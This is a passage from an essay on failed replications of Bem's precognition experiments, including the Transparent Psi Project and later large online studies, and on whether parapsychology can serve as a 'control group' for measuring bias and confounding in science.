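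Ten laboratories in nine countries ran the experiment between January 2020 and April 2022. Each experimenter had to submit a video of a practice session before starting. The program ran on a central server and sent the results straight to a public website in small batches, so that anybody could follow them and would notice if a bad session was dropped. Two outside researchers audited how the study was run, and a third auditor checked the software. They reported only minor problems, including a server log that kept overwriting itself.

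The plan was to stop collecting data at the first of several fixed points where four statistical tests all agreed. They agreed at the earliest one, after 2,115 participants had completed 37,836 erotic trials. The hit rate was 49.89%, and the data were 72 times more probable if people were guessing than if they could do better than chance.

Kekecs and colleagues ran simulations beforehand to see how small an effect the project could miss. If the true hit rate were 51% or more, the study would correctly support precognition more than 95% of the time, and at 50.7% it would do so 88% of the time. Sensitivity dropped quickly below that, and at 50.2% or less the study would wrongly find strong support for chance more than half the time.

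In the meta-analysis, the average effect size for this type of experiment was 0.14. A person's hit rate over 18 trials has a standard deviation of about 11.8 percentage points, so that effect size corresponds to a hit rate of about 51.7%, which the project would almost certainly have detected. The effect size of 0.06 found across all replications by others corresponds to 50.7%. The project had a good chance of missing an effect only if it was well below the published averages.

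The project also collected evidence on the experimenter effect. All the experimenters and laboratory heads filled in a questionnaire about the paranormal, scored from 0 to 36, and their scores had no detectable relation to the participants' hit rates. Most of the laboratory heads were sceptics. The clearest exception was Patrizio Tressoldi in Padua, who co-wrote the 90-experiment meta-analysis and scored 23. The only experimenter in his laboratory scored 22 and tested 291 people, so believers did play a fair part in the study.

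Researchers sympathetic to psi have also had trouble replicating the priming experiments. In *Examining implicit beliefs in a replication attempt of a time-reversed priming task*, Schlitz and Delorme (2021) recruited 32 experimenters to test 12 people each. They measured everyone's belief in psi with a questionnaire and a reaction-time test meant to reveal unspoken attitudes. They did not reproduce Bem's priming result. Two earlier experiments in the same series had also failed to support their preregistered hypotheses.

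Kekecs had invited Gelman to help design the Transparent Psi Project. Gelman declined, and published their exchange as *Why I'm not participating in the Transparent Psi Project* (2017). He thought preregistration was worthwhile but could not make up for tiny effects, noisy measurements and the lack of a good theory. Even with huge samples, he argued, one study might find a significant effect and the next might find one in the opposite direction. He did not find "an effect that's +0.003 on Monday and -0.002 on Tuesday" very interesting.

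Kekecs answered that a larger sample does solve the problem of a small effect. The task amounts to guessing future coin flips, so once the design rules out questionable research practices, he could not see what else would push the hit rate above 50%. He added that the main purpose was to learn whether a divided field could agree on what counts as credible evidence.

### An effect in the opposite direction

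The next project produced something close to what Gelman had described. *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025) used the Transparent Psi Project's procedure online. Kekecs was a co-author. A recruitment company supplied 26,483 participants, who were 49 years old on average and did the task on their own computers for a small voucher.

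In the standard sessions of Study 1, every correct guess revealed a picture. In the mixed sessions, half of the trials showed only a grey background whatever the participant chose, to check whether the pictures mattered. Neither set of sessions supported Bem's prediction, but the hit rate in the standard sessions was 49.48%, low enough to catch the researchers' attention. The preregistered test was only for hit rates above 50%, but a two-tailed test gave p = 0.042.

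They had ruled out this kind of unplanned analysis in their preregistration. They ran it because the data were public and somebody else would probably do so anyway, but decided to report the result only together with a new preregistered test of it. That test, Study 2, had more than three times as many erotic trials and a hit rate of 49.65% (p = 0.013), again below chance. Study 3 was even larger, with more than a 95% chance of detecting a deviation of the size seen so far, and its hit rate was 50.07%.

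| Study | Erotic trials | Participants' hit rate | Two-tailed p | Hit rate with a random generator guessing | Two-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, standard sessions | 37,836 | 49.48% | 0.042 | 49.98% | 0.934 |
| 1, mixed sessions | 37,836 | 50.10% | 0.699 | 49.93% | 0.774 |
| 2 | 127,000 | 49.65% | 0.013 | 50.17% | 0.234 |
| 3 | 217,800 | 50.07% | 0.496 | 49.83% | 0.106 |

The last two columns come from control runs. Walleczek and colleagues repeated each study without participants, using a second random number generator to choose left or right. A bias in the program or the analysis should have moved the hit rate away from 50% in these runs too, but none of them differed significantly from chance. In Studies 1 and 2 the control runs came after the participants had finished, so they could have missed a temporary fault. In Study 3 they ran at the same time.

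A random generator lacks human habits, such as preferring the right-hand curtain. That preference can change the hit rate only if the targets also favour one side, and the researchers found no such imbalance. The controls therefore make it unlikely that a technical fault explains Study 2, though they cannot rule out every possible fault.

The remaining explanations for the Study 2 result are chance and psi. Walleczek and colleagues consider a false positive more plausible, but they class the result as an "unidentified laboratory phenomenon" because they could not establish its cause. If psi were the explanation, participants in Study 2 would have sensed the erotic pictures and avoided them, while the same ability would have drawn Bem's students towards such pictures in 2011 and had no detectable effect in Study 3. Walleczek and colleagues note that parapsychologists have names for such reversals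 and disappearances, but no testable predictions about when they will happen.

Chance seems enough to explain the deficit. The mixed sessions of Study 1 had as many erotic trials as the standard ones and showed no deficit. The hit rate across all 420,472 erotic trials was about 49.9%, with a two-tailed p-value of roughly 0.16. The results of Study 3 alone are compatible with true hit rates from about 49.9% to 50.3%, which covers most of the range where the Transparent Psi Project was weak. Anyone who shares Bem's distrust of unsupervised online sessions can discount these results, but the Transparent Psi Project tested its participants in laboratories and also found chance results.

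The FORRT atlas entry for Bem's article includes nothing newer than these three studies. It lists eight replications, classifying seven as failures and one, by Walleczek and colleagues, as mixed. It omits the failed replication by the Transparent Psi Project and the positive replications in the 90-experiment meta-analysis.

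## Parapsychology as a control group for science

If precognition does not exist, then chance, selection and error produced every positive result that Bem and others reported. Parapsychology could then serve as an unintended control group for science. Drug trials give some patients a placebo because some people recover whatever they take, and the drug has to beat that recovery rate. A research field with nothing to find could provide a similar baseline for science, since all its positive results would be false.

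### How the idea developed

The statistician Persi Diaconis came close to this idea in 1991, when he wrote that parapsychology, if wrong, offers "a truly alarming massive case study of how statistics can mislead". Wagenmakers and his co-authors quoted him in *Why psychologists must change the way they analyze their data* and argued that Bem's experiments were such a case.

The medical researcher John Ioannidis made a general version of this argument in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005). He imagined a "null field" with no true effects to discover. Without bias, the effects that researchers measure in such a field should scatter around zero, so any consistent departure from zero measures the bias. In his example, none of 60 nutrients affects a certain tumour, but published studies link every one of them to a 20% to 40% higher risk for the people who eat the most. Those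 percentages would measure only the combined effect of selective reporting, flexible analysis and poor design. A few real effects among the 60 would hardly change this conclusion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, called parapsychology "the control group for science" in a 2009 blog post, *Frequentist Statistics Are Frequently Subjective*. Parapsychologists complain that they follow the normal rules but other scientists ignore their results. Yudkowsky was willing to believe them, and concluded that the rules were weak enough to sustain a field "in the complete absence of any subject matter". He wanted to make the rules strict enough to reject parapsychology's results, then apply them to every other science. His suggestions included lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0001.

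Allan Crossman expanded the idea into a short essay the same year and thought it might have originated with Michael Vassar, whom Yudkowsky also cites. Scott Alexander made it widely known with a 2014 essay responding to the draft of the 90-experiment meta-analysis. The meta-analysis reported a p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which easily passed Yudkowsky's stricter threshold. If psi is not real, the stricter threshold was not enough to prevent a false positive.

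### The argument and a way to test it

The argument has three premises:

1. Psi does not exist.
2. Parapsychologists use the same methods as other scientists.
3. Parapsychologists get positive results.

Normal methods can therefore produce positive results without a real effect, but this does not establish how often they do so in other fields. Alexander made a stronger claim on Slate Star Codex, that parapsychologists produce evidence about as easily as normal scientists do. The available counts do not show this. In the meta-analysis, 17 of the 90 experiments (19%) were significant, roughly four times what chance would give, compared with 97% of the original studies in the Reproducibility Project. The two collections differ too much for a fair comparison, because Bem and his co-authors looked for unpublished experiments and included failed replications, while the Reproducibility Project started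 from articles in leading journals.

Kekecs and colleagues restated the argument as a theory that an experiment could contradict. According to their "pure bias theory", questionable research practices, publication bias and poor methods produced all of parapsychology's positive findings. The theory predicts that an effect will disappear once researchers remove those problems. They noted that sceptics had held this view for years without formally testing it, mainly because nobody had good tools for showing that a study was free of bias.

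The Transparent Psi Project, run by Kekecs and colleagues, came out as the control-group theory predicts. This is real support, since the published record led believers to expect a hit rate above 50%. But the project tested only one of the many procedures parapsychologists use, and Kekecs and colleagues said it could not rule out psi in general.

### What a control group could measure

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of studies in the empty field succeed and 60% in another field do. If an effect is real, a study in the other field has an 80% chance of finding it. Let h be the share of that field's hypotheses that are true. If its false-positive rate is also 40%, then

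0.8h + 0.4(1 − h) = 0.6

and h = 0.5. Half the hypotheses are true. If the field's own false-positive rate is only 20%, the same calculation gives two thirds. The table adds two more rates and the share of positive results that are correct.

| False-positive rate in the other field | Hypotheses that are true | Positive results that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 44% |
| 40% | 50% | 67% |
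| 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 5% | 73% | 98% |

In Ioannidis's model, a false-positive rate of 40% instead of the nominal 5% means that bias turned about 37% of the analyses that should have been negative into positive ones. His model, like this example, treats every hypothesis as either true or false. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) notes that critics have found some of his assumptions too pessimistic.

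How well parapsychology works as a control group depends heavily on whether its error rate applies to other fields. In the comments on Alexander's essay, Ken Arromdee objected that careless or gullible people might be more likely both to believe in psychic powers and to study them. Parapsychologists could then match other scientists' success rate, despite having no real effects to find, by making more mistakes. Alexander replied that he doubted psychic researchers were generally as good as other researchers, though a few were. He said he had meant "control group" as a metaphor, and that the mistakes of the best parapsychologists could show other scientists what to improve. Arromdee answered that a mistake common in parapsychology might still be rare in other fields.

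Arromdee's objection defeats the numerical version of the argument. The control group metaphor still applies where investigators can find the same mistake in parapsychology and in other sciences, as they have with flexible analysis and selective reporting.

Parapsychologists may also be more careful than average, in which case their error rate would understate the problem in other fields. Kekecs and colleagues point out that the *European Journal of Parapsychology* tried an early form of registered reports in the 1970s, in which a journal reviews a study's plan before anyone knows the results. Another commenter on Alexander's essay cited a 2003 comparison in which journals on fringe topics did better than mainstream ones on several criteria, including the reporting of negative results. The commenter conceded that most of the criteria did not directly measure the quality of the experiments.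 In *Psychic pornography experiments can teach scientists a thing or two*, Stuart Ritchie, one of the three psychologists behind the British recall experiments, describes parapsychology as a former jester that embarrassed the rest of science, and presents the Transparent Psi Project as the standard that other researchers should now meet.

### Noise and confounding

The second argument in Alexander's essay does not depend on comparing success rates. He listed ten popular remedies for bad research, including large samples, replication, meta-analysis, Bayesian statistics and preregistration. By his count, Bem's meta-analysis satisfied all of them except preregistration and large effects. He argued that most of the ten guard against mistaking noise for a signal but do nothing about confounding, a systematic flaw that produces an effect whether or not the hypothesis is true.

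Suppose a flaw in the equipment raises the hit rate in a guessing task from 50% to 51%. In 2,500 guesses, the expected excess is 25 hits, or one standard deviation, which is unremarkable. In 40,000 guesses, it is 400 hits, or four standard deviations. More data make the flaw's effect more statistically significant, unlike a lucky streak, which fades. Repeating the experiment with the same equipment reproduces the flaw, a meta-analysis includes its effect in the average, and preregistration commits the researcher to using the flawed equipment.

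Random assignment removes many confounds, but most of the experiments in the meta-analysis already used it. Demanding large effects would also help, since poor technique rarely produces them consistently. However, scientists would then have to ignore small, real effects. Bem gave the example of aspirin, which prevents heart attacks with an effect size smaller than the one he reported for psi.

### The staring experiments

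Alexander's favourite evidence of a hidden confound was an experiment by a believer and a sceptic. Wiseman and Schlitz (1997), in *Experimenter Effects and the Remote Detection of Staring*, tested whether people react physically when somebody they cannot see stares at them. Marilyn Schlitz, who believes in psi, had found this effect before. Richard Wiseman, a sceptic who later worked with Ritchie on the recall experiments, had looked for it and found nothing. They each ran the same experiment in Wiseman's laboratory, with the same equipment and participants from the same pool.

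Each of them tested 16 people. The experimenter greeted the participant, attached electrodes to two fingers to record skin responses, and left. The experimenter picked up a sheet with the order of the trials only after leaving, then went to a separate room about 20 metres from the participant's. During 16 half-minute periods the experimenter stared at the participant on a video screen, and during another 16 looked away. The participant filled in a questionnaire and read bland magazines.

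Schlitz's participants had significantly stronger skin responses while she was staring at them (p = 0.04), but Wiseman's showed no significant difference when he stared (p = 0.64). Alexander found this baffling, because participants could not have learned when the staring would happen from how warmly or coldly the experimenter greeted them.

Alexander overstated the result. He wrote that Schlitz had found strong evidence of psychic powers, but p = 0.04 from 16 people is weak evidence. More importantly, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.17), so the experiment did not establish that it mattered who ran the session. Alexander also said that participants were assigned at random, but most went to whichever experimenter was free.

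Schlitz and Wiseman ran two more joint studies. According to the Psi Encyclopedia's *Experimenter Effects in Psi Research*, Schlitz again got a significant result in the second, though it is unclear whether it went in the same direction. The third, *Of two minds* (Schlitz, Wiseman and colleagues, 2006), separated greeting participants from staring at them, so that a different experimenter could do each. Participants showed no effect with either experimenter. Schlitz and colleagues left open whether the new design had disrupted a real psychic effect or whether the first two results had come from chance or subtle flaws.

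Chance is a simpler explanation for the whole series than the Psi Encyclopedia's suggestion that Wiseman's negative psychic influence cancelled out Schlitz's positive one in the third study. A two-by-two design should include sessions in which Schlitz did both jobs, and no combination produced a significant result.

Other research on experimenter effects in parapsychology is mixed. The encyclopedia describes a 2003 experiment by Watt and Ramakers in which nine believers and five disbelievers tested people on a concentration task. The people tested by believers scored significantly higher. It also lists studies in which the experimenter's manner or stated expectations made no significant difference, and says that nobody has done a meta-analysis of this research.

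### Researcher allegiance

Alexander's other example came from psychotherapy, where studies tend to favour whichever treatment the researcher prefers. He cited an effect size of 0.54 for this "allegiance effect", based on thirty meta-analyses. He also cited a 2013 finding by Munder that reviewers who believed in the effect tended to find a larger one.

Psychotherapy researchers still take allegiance seriously. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that many trials of humanistic therapy came from researchers who favoured a rival treatment. It cites an earlier review in which supportive therapy worked as well as other treatments for depression once the reviewers controlled for allegiance. This supports the direction of Alexander's claim, though not his exact figure.

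The 0.54 figure measures how closely results follow researchers' preferences, and either could influence the other. Some researchers may prefer a treatment because it works better, but a preference could also plausibly distort a trial. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (2015) mentions poorly trained therapists, the investigator's enthusiasm and unpublished negative results. If the therapists giving the rival treatment are badly trained, randomly assigning patients will not help, and adding patients will only make the misleading result more precise. This is confounding in Alexander's sense, and a more convincing example than the staring experiments. One remedy is to have supporters of each therapy plan and supervise their own side of the trial.

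### When more data stop helping

Confounding also limits what a huge Bayes factor can prove. The draft meta-analysis reported a Bayes factor of about a billion in favour of psi. Bem and his co-authors took odds of 10²⁰ to 1 against psi from Wagenmakers' paper and argued that their data should reduce those odds to 10¹¹ to 1. Alexander objected that they compared psi only with chance and left out the possibility that the experiments were flawed.

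To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the prior probability is one in a million that psi exists and one in ten that the literature is flawed, and that both hypotheses predict the data a billion times better than chance does.

| Explanation | Prior probability | Probability after the data |
|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | about 90% | about 1 in 110 million |
| Flawed literature | 10% | about 99.999% |
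| Psi | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |

Without the second row, the odds would favour psi by about a thousand to one. When that row is included, the data rule out chance, but psi remains very unlikely. Another hundred studies of the same kind would change almost nothing, because they could not distinguish psi from flaws in the experiments.

A better kind of study could help distinguish psi from flaws in the earlier experiments. Suppose a well-guarded experiment would succeed 95% of the time if psi were real, but only 1% of the time if flaws had produced the earlier results. One success would multiply the odds of psi against flaws by 95. Three would multiply them by about 857,000, enough to overcome initial odds of 100,000 to 1 in favor of flaws, provided the experiments did not share an undetected flaw. A failure would divide the odds of psi by about 20.

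Alexander also accused Wagenmakers of overconfidence for using a prior of 10⁻²⁰. This was partly unfair, because Wagenmakers and his co-authors offered the number "for illustrative purposes" and said they were not quantifying their own belief in psi, though they did put it very close to zero. But Alexander was right that nobody should hold such a prior. Someone who did would still put the probability of psi at only one in 100 billion after seeing a literature known to be flawless with a Bayes factor of a billion.

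### The record as a proponent reads it

The control-group argument cannot serve as evidence against psi, because it assumes that psi does not exist. Thomas Rabeyron, who co-wrote the 90-experiment meta-analysis, accepts the argument as a conditional. In *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False* (2020), he wrote that if psi does not exist, hundreds of researchers have fooled themselves or cheated for a century while using the best tools of science, and other respectable fields may also contain illusory results.

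But he also considered what would follow if psi exists. An experimenter's wishes might then influence the results directly. Ordinary experiments depend on the assumption that this doesn't happen, so a successful demonstration of psi would undermine the method that produced it. Rabeyron calls this the "psi paradox". He illustrates it with the ganzfeld experiments, in which a relaxed participant tries to identify an image that somebody elsewhere is looking at. Participants pick the right image out of four about 33% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Even if that figure is reliable, he argues, it could reflect telepathy, a glimpse of the later feedback or the experimenter's own psychic influence, and no experiment could distinguish between these explanations.

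He suggests that psi might explain part of the replication crisis. Researchers who hope for a result could unconsciously bring it about, and the effect would vanish when less hopeful colleagues repeated the experiment. On this view, mainstream findings with effect sizes of about 0.1 to 0.2 might be psi.

This account fits a positive result, a null result and a reversal equally well, so none of them is evidence for it. Rabeyron himself says that the usual psi experiments do not yield falsifiable claims about the source of an effect. Selective reporting also explains effects that shrink on repetition, and it makes the falsifiable prediction that the effect should vanish when researchers cannot choose what to report.

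### Selection or a lasting flaw?

Alexander believed that Bem had "definitely picked up a signal", either of psi or of poor technique. The large null results of 2023 and 2025 make a lasting flaw in Experiment 1's procedure unlikely. Such a flaw should have reappeared in the Transparent Psi Project, which followed that procedure closely and collected about 24 times as many erotic trials as Bem. The project's safeguards mainly targeted selective reporting and flexible analysis, and it found no effect. Together with the signs of selection in Bem's own data, this suggests that the remedies Alexander thought insufficient might have been enough here.

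Bem's laboratory may still have had an undetected flaw of its own, perhaps in the original program or in how his assistants handled sessions. The project's new software and tighter controls could have removed it. The results also provide little evidence about the other tasks in the meta-analysis.

The project also did not settle the question of experimenter effects. It detected no link between experimenters' beliefs and hit rates, but its estimate was imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the change in hit rate per point on the belief questionnaire ran from about −0.001 to 0.001. The most and least believing experimenters were 23 points apart, so the interval allows a difference of roughly two percentage points between them in either direction, compared with about three for Bem's whole effect.

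### Why "anything" is too strong

Parapsychology does not support Alexander's claim that people who put enough effort into a subject can "always" come up with experimental support for it. Its effect sizes are typically small, around 0.1 to 0.2, and come from noisy measurements where a slight bias is enough to produce them. Standard methods less easily produce a large false effect that any laboratory can reproduce. When Galak and colleagues had people practise words before a memory test, 68 of 69 recalled more of the practised words, and nobody has reported a comparable result for practice after the test.

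Parapsychology is also an unusual null field because it has survived. Researchers probably lost interest in topics where error produced few positive results, and nobody now thinks of those topics as fields. Rabeyron mentions that some parapsychologists give up after repeated failures and even become sceptics, which leaves the more successful ones to carry on. Judging all null research by parapsychology may therefore overstate how often error produces positive results.
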